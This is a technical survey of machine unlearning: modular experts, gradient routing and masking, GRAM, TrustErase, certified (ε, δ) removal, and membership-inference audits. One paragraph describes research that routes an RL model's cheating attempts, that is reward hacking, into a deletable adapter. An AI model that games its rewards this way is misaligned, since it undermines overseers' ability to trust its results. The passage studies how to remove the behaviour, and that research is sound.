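The guarantee covers only the data set the owner supplied. The team used a classifier to pull news articles out of a web crawl. Any article it missed would have stayed in the public training data, and withdrawing the news expert would have no effect on it. The operator also cannot remove one journalist's work by deleting a part, because the smallest removable part holds the whole news collection. The owner would have to retrain its expert without her articles.

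Even after an exact withdrawal, a model can still produce text from the withdrawn data. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether any of ten attempts closely reproduced the rest. FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents. The public model, which had not been trained on the mathematics data, still reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some documents are easy to predict from their openings.

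### Gradient routing

Separate training works only as well as the developer sorts the records, and often nobody can list the forget set for a dangerous capability. Researchers designed joint training partly for this situation.

During training, software calculates a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of that weight's next change. Cloud and colleagues' gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by numbers that depend on the record. Multiplying by 1 leaves the update unchanged, and multiplying by 0 blocks it. The developer can therefore let the whole model process a record while restricting which weights learn from it.

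Their main test used a model with 28 million weights and a collection of children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons to certain layers and trained the model from scratch, steering updates from selected words in the forest stories towards the new neurons. Then they deleted those neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. During the initial training, layers without added neurons learned from the forest stories as usual.

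Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with filtering, which trains a model only on the stories not labelled as forest stories. When every forest story was labelled, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain on forests. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more forest knowledge than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. Another design, which trained a separate removable expert on forest stories, failed as soon as labels were missing, because the unlabelled forest stories trained the expert that was kept.

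The proposed explanation for the advantage is an effect called absorption. Labelled forest stories train the reserved neurons to recognise forests. Those neurons then help to predict unlabelled forest stories too, which reduces the error and leaves the other weights less to learn.

The evidence from their larger model, with 700 million weights, is weaker. They routed only 20 words related to virology and then deleted the reserved weights. This raised the error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the deletion initially did more damage outside virology than within it. After 32 steps of repair and a little retraining on two virology documents, the error was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on educational text. These increases are relative to the same model before the deletion, so they do not measure how close it came to a model trained without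 virology.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, closed some of the gaps in the earlier method. Its method reserves a small part of every layer, typically one of 32 attention heads and 64 of several thousand hidden units, and divides the training data into three streams.

- **Labelled forget records** pass through the whole model but update only the reserved weights.
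- **Labelled retain records** pass through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest learns to work without them.
- **Unlabelled records** pass through the whole model and update all of it.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The team first trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. Text in both languages updated the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, because Spanish uses many tokens that English does not. To test the effect of missing labels, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the weights that stayed, whereas all of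 it would have with data filtering.

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but even the largest is tiny by current standards.

The second experiment is closer to a real request. The team trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. The table gives each model's loss of ability as a share of training computation. A figure of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same error with 38% less computation.

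| Test articles | Selective masking | Trained without biology | Trained without biology and related fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General topics | 5% to 6% | −10% | −15% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models spent the freed computation on the remaining articles.

The masked model did well at knowledge removal. It ended up with less knowledge of biology than either filtered model and more knowledge of the related fields than the stricter one. But it did poorly at influence removal, for which the natural reference is the model trained without the biology articles. The masked model lost far more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than that model did.

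Shilov and colleagues also measured how much retraining would restore the biology knowledge. The masked model needed 92 million biology tokens to match the error of an unfiltered model, as did the model with stricter filtering. The model with only biology filtered out needed 85 million, and a model treated with an ordinary unlearning method after training needed 13 million. In a separate comparison with a filtered model of equal general ability, the masked model relearned faster at the start. The team takes this as a sign that some of the knowledge was removed only superficially.

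Developers may also want to keep the full model for trusted users, such as medical researchers. The standard set-up works poorly for them because a few reserved weights cannot learn much, and the model had an 85% penalty on biology even before the removal. When the team reserved more weights and let biology articles update some of the shared ones, that penalty fell to 30%. However, the penalty after removal also fell, from 99% to 88%, which means more biology knowledge stayed in the model.

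### Successors in 2026

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends joint training to several removable parts in one model. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each sensitive subject. A developer can then give one group of users the model with its virology module and another group the model without it. Training a separate filtered model for each group would offer the same choice, but would cost five times as much in the paper's example with five versions.

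GRAM is designed to train the shared weights on the sensitive data too. On each batch of virology text, it always updates the virology module, and with a set probability it also updates the shared weights, which are the embeddings, the attention layers and the main part of each layer. In the experiment with an 800-million-weight model, that probability was 0.5, so about half of the virology batches changed weights that stay in the model after the module is removed.

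GRAM's results are still close to those of filtering. Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error, so 1 means no loss. In a test using models with 26 million weights and four removable story topics, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it kept, and separately filtered models averaged 0.96. With the module for alien encounters attached, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, one of the removed topics, and the filtered model scored 0.65. Even a model that never saw those stories scores well above zero, because it learns most of the same language from other stories.

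They report that GRAM also gives results close to those of filtering on models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and that it removes far more knowledge than filtering when only some of the data has labels. To test whether the knowledge could be recovered, they retrained the models on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. They describe this as the amount of data a limited adversary would have, and expect that retraining on more would partly recover the knowledge even in filtered models.

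Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply the same idea to a model that learns from rewards for its own attempts. They train two adapters together over a frozen base model, steer updates from attempts flagged as cheating into one of them, and later delete that adapter. The remaining adapter was trained while the deleted one was switched on, and it learned from attempts that both adapters had shaped. This differs from the adapter deletion described earlier, though an auditor could confuse the two because both methods freeze the base and remove an adapter.

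### TrustErase: choosing the targets before training

The methods so far need the developer to choose in advance which data each removable part will hold. Hendrix, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustErase*, require a list of everything that anyone may later ask to have forgotten. Their system classifies images. It uses a LoRA adapter with a small extra matrix between the two thin ones:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BC*ₖ*A*

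The team calls *C*ₖ a passport. They generate a random one for each target, for example one for each of the 100 categories in the CIFAR-100 image collection, and never change it. They then train *B* and *A* on all the images with all the passports. When the cat passport is in place, training moves probability away from the answer "cat" and preserves the other categories. The operator can later make the model forget cats by inserting the cat passport, with no further training and no access to the images.

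The targets must be fixed beforehand because *B* and *A* work properly only with passports used in their training. A new random matrix would scramble the adapter's effect. Hendrix and colleagues partly relax this requirement with a second network that combines existing passports, although it cannot add a target that was never on the list. Of 100 combinations it had not been trained on, 96 produced complete forgetting.

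The support company would need 1,000 targets to cover its customers individually. The team tested up to 100 targets and warns that the training goals for 1,000 or more may interfere with one another in the shared matrices. The system also cannot give each record its own passport, so it can forget records only in groups fixed in advance.

On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten categories, the TrustErase model classified none of the images in the forgotten category correctly and 96.8% of the others. A model retrained without the category also scored zero on it, and 96.5% on the rest. The zero score is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, since suppressing it would produce the same score. A membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a record was in its training data, succeeded at a rate of 0.22 against TrustErase and 0.14 against the retrained model.

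The design rules out a claim of influence removal. A passport is a set of random numbers and holds nothing learned from any image. Everything learned from the cat pictures is in *B* and *A*, which are not removed. Inserting the cat passport is a form of suppression, because it switches the model to a behaviour it was trained to produce. The system's audit can confirm which passport a released adapter contains, but that does not change what the weights learned.

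### Why joint training is not exact

Even with selective masking, where labelled forget records never update the shared weights, those records still affect them. A model with two weights shows how. Suppose it predicts by adding a shared weight *r* and a reserved weight *f*, and each update moves *r* by a tenth of the remaining error:

new *r* = *r* + 0.1 × (correct answer − *r* − *f*)

Now an unlabelled record arrives whose correct answer is 1, while *r* is still 0.

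- If the forget set was never used, *f* is 0. The error is 1, and *r* rises to 0.1.
- If labelled forget records have already raised *f* to 0.5, the error is only 0.5, and *r* rises to 0.05.

The developer then sets *f* to zero. The shared weight *r* is 0.05, but retraining without the forget set would have made it 0.1. The value of *r* therefore depends on the forget records, even though none of them ever updated it.

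This is the same absorption that lets joint training tolerate missing labels, but it also means that the remaining weights differ from those of the reference model. A developer could avoid most of the dependence by labelling every record and switching off the reserved weights for all retained records. That would amount to separate training and would lose the protection against missed records.

No proof in these papers bounds how much a large model, after removal, differs from one trained without the data. The developer has to compare the two models, and the result holds only for the models and tests in that comparison.

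### What a certificate can say about each design

In every design except TrustErase, an inspector can see that the module is gone or that its weights are zero, which supports a plain claim that it was removed. A claim about the data has to be worded differently for each design.

| Design | Wording it supports | What would make the wording false |
|---|---|---|
| Sharded adapters | "We retrained the affected adapter without the listed records. For fine-tuning, this is exact unlearning." | The records also influenced another shard, the grouping or the rule for combining adapters |
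| FlexOlmo | "We removed the owner's expert and router row. The data set that the owner supplied affected no remaining weight." | The operator adjusted the router rows together and did not redo the adjustment |
| Gradient routing, selective masking, GRAM | "We removed the reserved weights. On the listed tests, the model performed similarly to one trained without the labelled records, and relearning took a similar amount of data." | The developer made no such comparison, or the two models differed by more than the stated margin |
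| TrustErase | "We switched the model to a setting trained not to recognise the listed category." | The category had no passport during training |

Supporting the wording for jointly trained modules takes a lot of compute, because the comparison requires a filtered model of the same size. Training one for every removal would cancel the saving from joint training. A developer will probably compare smaller models instead and assume the pattern holds at larger sizes. The certificate should then give the sizes of both the models compared and the model in service. The published comparisons for GRAM stop at 5 billion weights.

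## Removing influence from shared weights with a proved bound

Certified unlearning relies on a proof instead of a comparison with a filtered model. The developer adjusts the shared weights, adds random noise, and proves an (ε, δ) bound on how much the result differs from retraining. Some published values of ε are so large that the bound is useless.

### What ε and δ allow

Because training is partly random, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, compare how probable each outcome is under unlearning and under retraining. Take any set *T* of possible models, for example all the models that give the customer's phone number when asked. The guarantee requires that, for every such set,

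P(unlearned model is in *T*) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in *T*) + δ

P(retrained model is in *T*) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in *T*) + δ

The first line rules out traces of the forget set that a retrained model would rarely show. The second rules out excessive forgetting.

The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10. The number δ allows for rare failures of any severity. Suppose a method properly retrains the model except once in 100,000 runs, when it returns the original model untouched. It still meets the guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001.

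These numbers are easier to judge as limits on a test. An inspector receives one model and has to decide whether the company unlearned or retrained it. Her test wrongly flags 5% of retrained models. The models she flags form one of the sets in the definition, so the first inequality limits her detection rate, the share of unlearned models that she correctly flags:

detection ≤ e^ε × 5% + δ

For large ε this exceeds 100%. The second inequality, applied to the models she does not flag, then gives the tighter limit:

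detection ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (95% − δ)

The table takes the lower of the two limits, with δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.996% |

At ε = 0.1 the inspector can do little better than guess, but at ε = 10 the bound is too loose to protect anyone, although the method may leak less than the bound allows. The bound applies to every possible test, including ones not yet invented, whereas a membership test against a retrained model shows only what that test can detect.

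A certificate has to state the definition of ε as well as its value. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2026) defines ε as the distance between two bell curves that the inspector would have to tell apart. Under that definition, ε = 1 allows a detection rate of 26.0% at the same false-positive rate, nearly twice the figure in the table.

### A Newton step, a bound and some noise

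Guo and colleagues' method works for linear classifiers, which multiply each number in an input by a weight and add up the results. The support company might use one to sort incoming questions. A frozen public language model would turn each question into a list of numbers, and the company would train only the linear classifier that takes those numbers as input.

To remove a record, the method first estimates where retraining would have ended. Suppose a model has a single weight, and training minimises half its squared distance from the records 1, 2 and 6. Training ends at their average, 3. To remove the 6, the company looks at the error on the other two records. At 3, the slope of that error is (3 − 1) + (3 − 2) = 3, and its curvature is 2. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature and moves the weight by the result:

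3 − 3/2 = 1.5

This is the average of 1 and 2, so one step reproduces retraining exactly. One step is always exact for squared error because the curvature is the same everywhere.

Most classifiers use logistic regression, which outputs a probability. There the curvature changes from place to place, and the step lands slightly off target. The slope of the error on the retain set would be zero at the retrained optimum, so the slope that remains after the step measures the miss. For logistic regression, Guo and colleagues prove that this remaining slope is at most

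1 / (λ²(*n* − 1))

where *n* is the number of records, each scaled to a length of at most 1, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With 10,001 questions and λ = 0.01, the limit is 1. They also compute a limit from the actual data, which was several orders of magnitude lower in their test on handwritten digits.

After removal, a model can be very close to one retrained without the record and still reveal that the record was used. Guo and colleagues describe a model with one weight per record, where the weight is exactly zero if the record was never used. If removal leaves that weight at 0.001, anyone who sees it knows that the record was used.

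The company hides the Newton step's remaining error with noise, which it has to add during the original training. It draws a random vector *b* and trains on the usual loss plus *b* · *w*, where *w* is the list of weights. After the Newton step, the weights differ slightly from those that retraining with *b* would have produced, but they are exactly the weights that retraining with a slightly different random vector would have produced. If the noise is large compared with the error, the two vectors are almost equally probable, and an observer cannot tell which one the company drew. A company that trained its classifier without this noise cannot use the method until it retrains with it.

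More noise hides more removals but makes the classifier less accurate. Guo and colleagues trained classifiers on features that a frozen image model extracted from a million photographs of scenes. Supporting more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

Unusual records used up more of the allowance than typical ones. Removing oddly shaped digits took much larger Newton steps than removing standard ones, so removing the record of a customer with an unusual problem would use more of the allowance than removing that of a customer who had forgotten a password.

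### Why the proof needs convexity

A convex loss with a penalty on large weights has only one minimum, so retraining has one definite result. The gradient at the current weights indicates how far they are from that minimum. The penalty also keeps the curvature from falling below a fixed value, which limits the length of the Newton step.

A neural network's error surface has many minima. Retraining may reach a different minimum from the original model's, and a Newton step from the original doesn't show which one. The slope is zero at every minimum, so a small slope no longer shows that the model is close to the retrained one. In some directions the curvature may be near zero, which can make the step very large, or negative, which can move the model toward higher error. Guo and colleagues list removal from such models as an open problem.

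Even with a convex surface, researchers disagree about how many Newton steps are needed when a model has about as many weights as training records. In *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) prove that one step is unreliable for removing even a single record and that the method needs at least two. Pandey and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, prove that one step is enough under the bell-curve definition with normally distributed noise. They attribute the difference to the older definition, which requires too much noise in this setting. The company's sorter could be such a model if it has a thousand weights and was trained on a few thousand questions.

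### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that does not depend on the shape of the error surface. Its main method has three steps.

1. Scale the weights down if their overall length exceeds a limit, *C*₀.
2. Fine-tune on the retain set, cap the length of each gradient at *C*₁, and add fresh random noise to every weight after each update.
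3. Once the noise is sufficient for the chosen ε and δ, continue with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set.

The proof compares two runs of this procedure, one starting from the original model and one from a model that never used the forget set. The first step puts the two starting points at most 2*C*₀ apart. The cap limits how much further each update can separate them, and the noise gradually makes them harder to tell apart. Ordinary fine-tuning cannot restore the lost information, because it uses only the retain set. The proof does not assume convexity. A variant, model clipping, limits the length of the full weight vector at every step instead of limiting the gradients.

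The reference model in this proof is a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure, so the guarantee still holds if the noise ruins both models equally.

Koloskova and colleagues tested networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, removing a random tenth of the training images at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, the larger network reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data with unlearning and 30 with retraining. At a target of 30%, the saving was up to half. They also trained a small three-layer network on top of a frozen, publicly trained image model. On the harder CIFAR-100 collection, this network reached 60% accuracy after 32 passes with unlearning and 34 with retraining. For a saving that small, a company might as well retrain, since it could then claim exact unlearning.

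Differential privacy is an alternative that needs no removal step, because it limits during training how much any record can affect the model. But its ε grows with the number of records removed together. In the CIFAR-100 test, a model trained this way stayed below 20% accuracy even at an ε of 50, which is a much weaker guarantee.

Noisy fine-tuning scales badly because every weight receives noise. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, so at the same setting a network with 4.36 million weights receives about 15 times as much noise as one with 20,000. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

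Their remedy is to divide the weights into blocks, usually along random directions, and add noise to one block at a time while the others stay fixed. Each step then does less damage, and the model recovers better afterwards. ViT-Tiny ended at 88% to 89% accuracy with ε = 30 and about 90% with ε = 50.

The accuracy is impressive, but the guarantees rule out almost nothing. At ε = 30, the guarantee allows the inspector a detection rate that differs from 100% only in the thirteenth decimal place. Dolgova and Stich used an ε of 165,000 for ResNet-18, a standard image network.

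The certificate also depends on an estimate, because Dolgova and Stich replace the worst-case distance between the two starting models with one measured in ten pairs of training runs, with and without a comparable set of records. Even if all ten distances stay below a limit, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence, so ten pairs cannot establish a limit that fails only once in 100,000 cases. If the real distance is twice the estimate, the main term in ε becomes four times as large. Training the ten pairs also takes far more computation than retraining once, so the method saves computation only if the company can use the estimate for many deletions.

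Dolgova and Stich's reason for replacing the worst-case distance also raises a question about where the saving in the earlier results came from. Koloskova and colleagues' proof covers any two starting points, including random weights. If noisy fine-tuning from the old model reliably produces a good model in 23 passes, then at a small ε it must do nearly as well from random weights. The procedure would then be a faster way to retrain, and some of the reported saving may come from it rather than from anything useful that the old model kept. Dolgova and Stich present this as a tension rather than a strict impossibility, because a slightly lower chance of success could change the retraining time considerably.

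### What the bound covers

The bound's ε is a property of the randomised algorithm, so examining a single model file cannot verify it. The evidence for the bound is the proof, the settings used, and a record that the company ran the algorithm with properly random noise.

The company also has to keep the noise *b* secret. An auditor who knew *b* and had the retain set could recognise the unlearned model by calculating the remaining slope in Guo and colleagues' method. With a cryptographic proof of execution, the company could show that it ran the procedure and still keep *b* secret.

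The proof's assumptions belong in the certificate too. Suppose the company has deleted its old transcripts under its retention policy and no longer has a retain set. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, use a similar data set instead and add more noise the less similar it is. Their proof requires a strongly convex loss and the exact statistical distance between the original and substitute data. That distance is unknown in practice, so they estimate it from the model and the substitute data, and acknowledge that the guarantee may then be weaker.

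The bound applies to a stated forget set and training stage. In their experiments with a frozen image model, Koloskova and colleagues certify the whole classifier because the frozen part is public and did not change, but the guarantee covers only the later training.

Like any claim of influence removal, the bound does not guarantee that the model has lost a fact or a capability. If a retrained assistant learned the customer's phone number from her husband's call, the unlearned assistant would give it out just as often, even with ε = 0.

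### Repeated requests

The company will receive more than one deletion request. Suppose it starts each removal from the previous unlearned model, with a separate guarantee for each step. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* gives the combined guarantee for two such steps as 2ε and (1 + e^ε)δ. Ten removals at ε = 0.1 therefore add up to ε = 1, which raises the inspector's maximum detection rate from 5.5% to 13.6%. After 100 removals, ε is 10 and the guarantee is worthless.

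Guo and colleagues instead fix ε in advance and keep a running total of the possible miss. That total must not exceed σε/*c*, where σ is the scale of the noise and *c* = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the limit is about 2.28. If each removal adds 0.01, the company can process 228 removals before it has to retrain with new noise. The guarantee covers all the removed records together.

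Batching deletions saves work when a company retrains, but with Newton steps it can use more of this budget than removing records one at a time. In the worst case, removing ten records in one step uses about 100 times as much as removing one, whereas ten separate steps use ten times as much.

Noisy fine-tuning avoids the running total if the company uses the worst-case distance. Each run trains only on the records that remain, and the proof holds for any starting weights, so the latest run covers everyone who has left so far.

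All these calculations assume that requests are non-adaptive, meaning that nobody chooses one after seeing the model. Koloskova and colleagues state that their definition covers sequences of such requests. Real requests are often adaptive. For example, the customer may ask for deletion because the assistant gave her number to a stranger. Gupta and colleagues studied adaptive requests in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021).

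The proof can fail for Guo and colleagues' method when a deletion request depends on the published weights. The company draws *b* once, and *b* affects those weights. Suppose an outsider asks for deletion only if a particular weight is unusually high. If the request arrives, *b* is more likely than usual to be a vector that raises that weight. Retraining would draw a new *b* without this bias, so a tester might distinguish the retrained model from the unlearned one more often than ε allows.

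Exact unlearning has the same weakness. Suppose the company assigns customers to ten shards at random, and outsiders work out from the adapters' answers who is in the first shard. If all of those customers leave, the shard is empty, whereas retraining with a new random assignment would spread the remaining customers across all ten. Assigning customers by customer number removes this particular problem, because retraining would use the same assignment.

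A company that publishes its model, or lets customers query it, should therefore say whether its proof covers adaptive requests. If the proof does not cover them, retraining with fresh randomness after each batch is safer than continuing to use the old budget.

### Measuring ε by attack

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* estimates a lower limit by attacking the unlearning algorithm. The attacker knows the training and unlearning procedures, the model's initial weights and the order of the training data, and can rerun both procedures many times. The attacker sees the unlearned model but not the original one, and does not know the random noise drawn in each run.

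The auditors divide the candidate forget data into batches. In each run, they train a model on the retain set and a random half of the batches, then unlearn that half. The attacker guesses which batches the model trained on and may skip any it is unsure about. If unlearning worked perfectly, the guesses would be no better than chance. A formula converts the number of correct guesses into a 95%-confidence lower bound on ε.

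The team audited two certified algorithms on a small CIFAR-100 classifier. One was model clipping, which Koloskova, a co-author of the audit, helped develop. The other was rewind-to-delete, which returns to an earlier point in training, continues on the retain set and adds noise at the end. The audit's lower limits for model clipping were about zero at every setting, even where the proved ε was 100,000. The limits for rewind-to-delete were somewhat higher but still small.

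Methods without a valid proof did much worse. The table gives their lower limits on ε for CIFAR-100 and for a model trained on Shakespeare's plays, where the forget set was the lines of 33 roles.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, mostly separate categories | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton-style update plus noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
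| Fine-tuning on the retain set only | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |

The Newton-style update has a proof for convex losses, but the team applied it to neural networks, where the proof does not hold. A certificate with the proved ε for such a model would have been badly wrong, and an auditor could have spotted the problem by checking the proof's assumptions.

A fourth method alternated training on the retain set with steps that raised the error on the forget set. When the forget images came from mostly separate categories, the method's lower limit rose from 0 to 18 and then to 66 as the forgetting steps became less frequent.

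The contrast between certified and uncertified methods comes partly from how they were tested. For the uncertified methods on CIFAR-100, the attacker guessed about thousands of single images, which allows very high scores. The model clipping test used six batches of 750 images and 100 runs. By the paper's formula, a perfect score would have shown only that ε was at least about 3.2, so the test could not have refuted a claim of 5, let alone 100,000. A score near zero is still good evidence that this particular attack failed. The main test also assumes δ = 0, while both certified algorithms allow a small positive δ, so even a high score would not strictly disprove their claims.

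If the measured lower limit exceeds the claimed ε for the same definition and δ, either an assumption is false or the software has an error. If the measured value is far below the proved one, the true ε could be anywhere between them, since the proved bound may be too loose or the attack too weak. The team tested this on simple convex problems, where they expected the two numbers to be closer. The gap did shrink for a one-dimensional cubic loss and for linear regression, but for a logistic loss the measured value was again zero. Even with 200,000 test models, the lower limit from their best attack could not be much above 10.

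A certificate should therefore give the proved ε as the guarantee and the measured value only as a test result. A method without a proof has no guaranteed upper limit on ε. A provider who audited gradient ascent only on the Shakespeare model could truthfully report a lower limit of 0.17, but the same method scored around 80 on CIFAR-100.

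## Testing whether the data still has influence

A company that uses gradient ascent, or another method without a proof of removal, has to test the result. The usual test is membership inference, which guesses whether a model was trained on a given record. Many researchers take a score near 0.5 as a sign of forgetting. Gulati and Wunder found that relying on this score can lead people to reject a correct removal or accept a ruined model, and they propose an audit that guards against both errors.

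### What an AUC of 0.5 means

A model usually predicts text it trained on better than other text. A simple attack therefore measures the model's loss on a record, which is the average of −log *p* over the record's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Some texts are easy for any model, so Gulati and Wunder divide by the base model's loss on the same text:

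membership score = loss of the tested model ÷ loss of the base model

If the base model's loss on a transcript is 2.5 and the fine-tuned model's is 1.5, the score is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. A low score suggests that the fine-tuned model was trained on the transcript.

The auditor compares the forget set's scores with those of records the model never trained on, using the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen forget record has a higher score than a randomly chosen comparison record. Suppose three of the customer's transcripts score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and two unused transcripts score 0.8 and 1.0. The customer's transcript has the higher score in only one of the six possible pairs (0.9 against 0.8), so the AUC is 1/6, or about 0.17.

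An AUC of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the two groups. An AUC of 0.17 separates them as well as 0.83 would, because an attacker can reverse the guess. Some papers nevertheless treat a lower AUC as better, including *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026), even though it also gives 0.5 as the value for random guessing. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) instead uses the absolute distance from 0.5, and warns that a small distance is not evidence of complete removal.

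Reading 0.5 as forgetting also requires a comparison group that scores as the forget records would if the model had never trained on them.

### Checking the test on a retrained model

Gulati and Wunder check the comparison group before judging any unlearning method. They run the membership test on exactly retrained reference models and reject the comparison if the average AUC over the training runs falls outside 0.45 to 0.55.

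They tried this with two language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two collections of text. ArxivMIA contains abstracts of scientific papers, and BookMIA contains passages from books. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Collection and comparison group | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA, original group | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA, original group | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| BookMIA, matched group | not tested | 0.523 |

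On BookMIA with the original group, the test showed a strong trace of records that had never been used to fine-tune the models. An auditor who skipped this check would have concluded that a correct deletion had failed.

The error came from the benchmark's labels, which were designed for detecting pretraining data. Books labelled 1 were probably in that data, and books labelled 0 probably were not. Gulati and Wunder drew both the forget set and the retain set from the books labelled 1, and the comparison group from those labelled 0. Training on the retain set probably helped the model more with other books from the same pool, including the forget set, than with the comparison books.

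For the matched group, they used books labelled 1 that had been left out of fine-tuning. They made this change after seeing the failure, and only for Qwen, so it explains the failure on Qwen but doesn't show that BookMIA always fails. The texts in the two collections also differ in length. Every scored BookMIA passage reached the 512-token limit, while almost no ArxivMIA abstract did.

Testing the base model alone would have missed the problem. Before fine-tuning, the AUC was about 0.46 on both collections.

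### Finding a fair comparison group

The support company needs transcripts that it never used in training, from similar customers and the same period. It should set some aside at random before it trains the adapter. If a company has already trained on every transcript, newer ones are a poor substitute because they will mention new products and faults.

Research on pretraining data shows that differences in date can inflate the scores of membership inference attacks. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compared two groups of Wikipedia text that the models had not trained on. On average, text from the same period as the training data shared 39.3% of its seven-token sequences with that data, while later text shared 13.9%. Attacks scored much better when the later text served as the non-members, partly because they were detecting its date. BookMIA has the same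 fault, because its non-member books first appeared in or after 2023, according to *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024).

An auditor can look for such differences without using the model. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership attacks on language models, trained a classifier on word counts alone. The classifier separated member books from non-member books with an AUC of 0.89, even with the first and last tenth of each book cut to remove standard wording. If a similar classifier can tell the customer's transcripts from the comparison group, the company should choose another group. This check takes far less compute than retraining, but checking whether the membership test itself works properly requires the retrained model.

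The auditor should also run the test on the original fine-tuned model, before removal. If the AUC is already 0.5, the test cannot detect the data, and the same score after removal does not show that the removal worked. This often happens with pretraining data. *CheckMIABench* (2026) ran several attacks on a cleaned split of The Pile, a large training collection, with models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. No attack's AUC was significantly above 0.5, although the models had trained on half of the test texts. A company therefore cannot use a score of 0.5 to show that the base model never saw the customer's forum post.

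### How far a model moves when nobody deletes anything

A removal should change the model's predictions on the forget set and leave its other predictions mostly alone. Gulati and Wunder measure this with the targeted shift fraction. For any set of records *P*,

shift(*P*) = (loss after removal on *P* − loss before removal on *P*) ÷ (retrained model's loss on the forget set − loss before removal on the forget set)

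On the forget set, a shift of 0 means the loss did not change, and a shift of 1 means it changed as much as retraining would have changed it. Suppose the loss on the forget set is 1.5 before removal, 2.0 after removal and 2.3 for the retrained model. The shift is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. If the loss on the retain set rose from 1.50 to 1.58, the shift there is 0.08 ÷ 0.8, or 0.10.

The loss can also change for reasons unrelated to deletion, so they measured three controls. For the first, a refit, they trained again on all 1,000 records with different randomness. For the second, a routine update, they continued training the original model on 200 new records. For the third, they applied the routine update to the exactly retrained model. The table gives the average shift on the forget set.

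| Model | ArxivMIA | BookMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on all records | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Routine update, no deletion | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Exact retraining | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Exact retraining, then routine update | 0.911 | 0.947 |

Random variation between training runs had almost no effect on the average. But an ordinary maintenance update produced 13% of the full shift on ArxivMIA without deleting anything, so a reported shift of 0.13 would not be evidence of removal. The update also shifted the retrained model, so an auditor should compare models with the same update history.

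### Four conditions on the same model

Once the comparison group has passed its check, a model has to meet four conditions.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Membership | The AUC is above 0.45 and below 0.55 |
| Targeted shift | The shift is at least 0.50 on the forget set and between −0.20 and 0.20 on the retain set |
| Utility | Perplexity rises by no more than 10% on the retain set and on held-out text |
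| Run validity | The run finishes with no infinite or undefined loss and no batch loss above 20 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. The ratio of the new perplexity to the old is therefore

e^(loss after removal − loss before removal)

In the example above, the loss on the retain set rose by 0.08, which raises perplexity by 8.3% and passes. The formula for the shift becomes unreliable if retraining hardly changes the loss on the forget set, so the model fails the condition if that change is smaller than 0.001.

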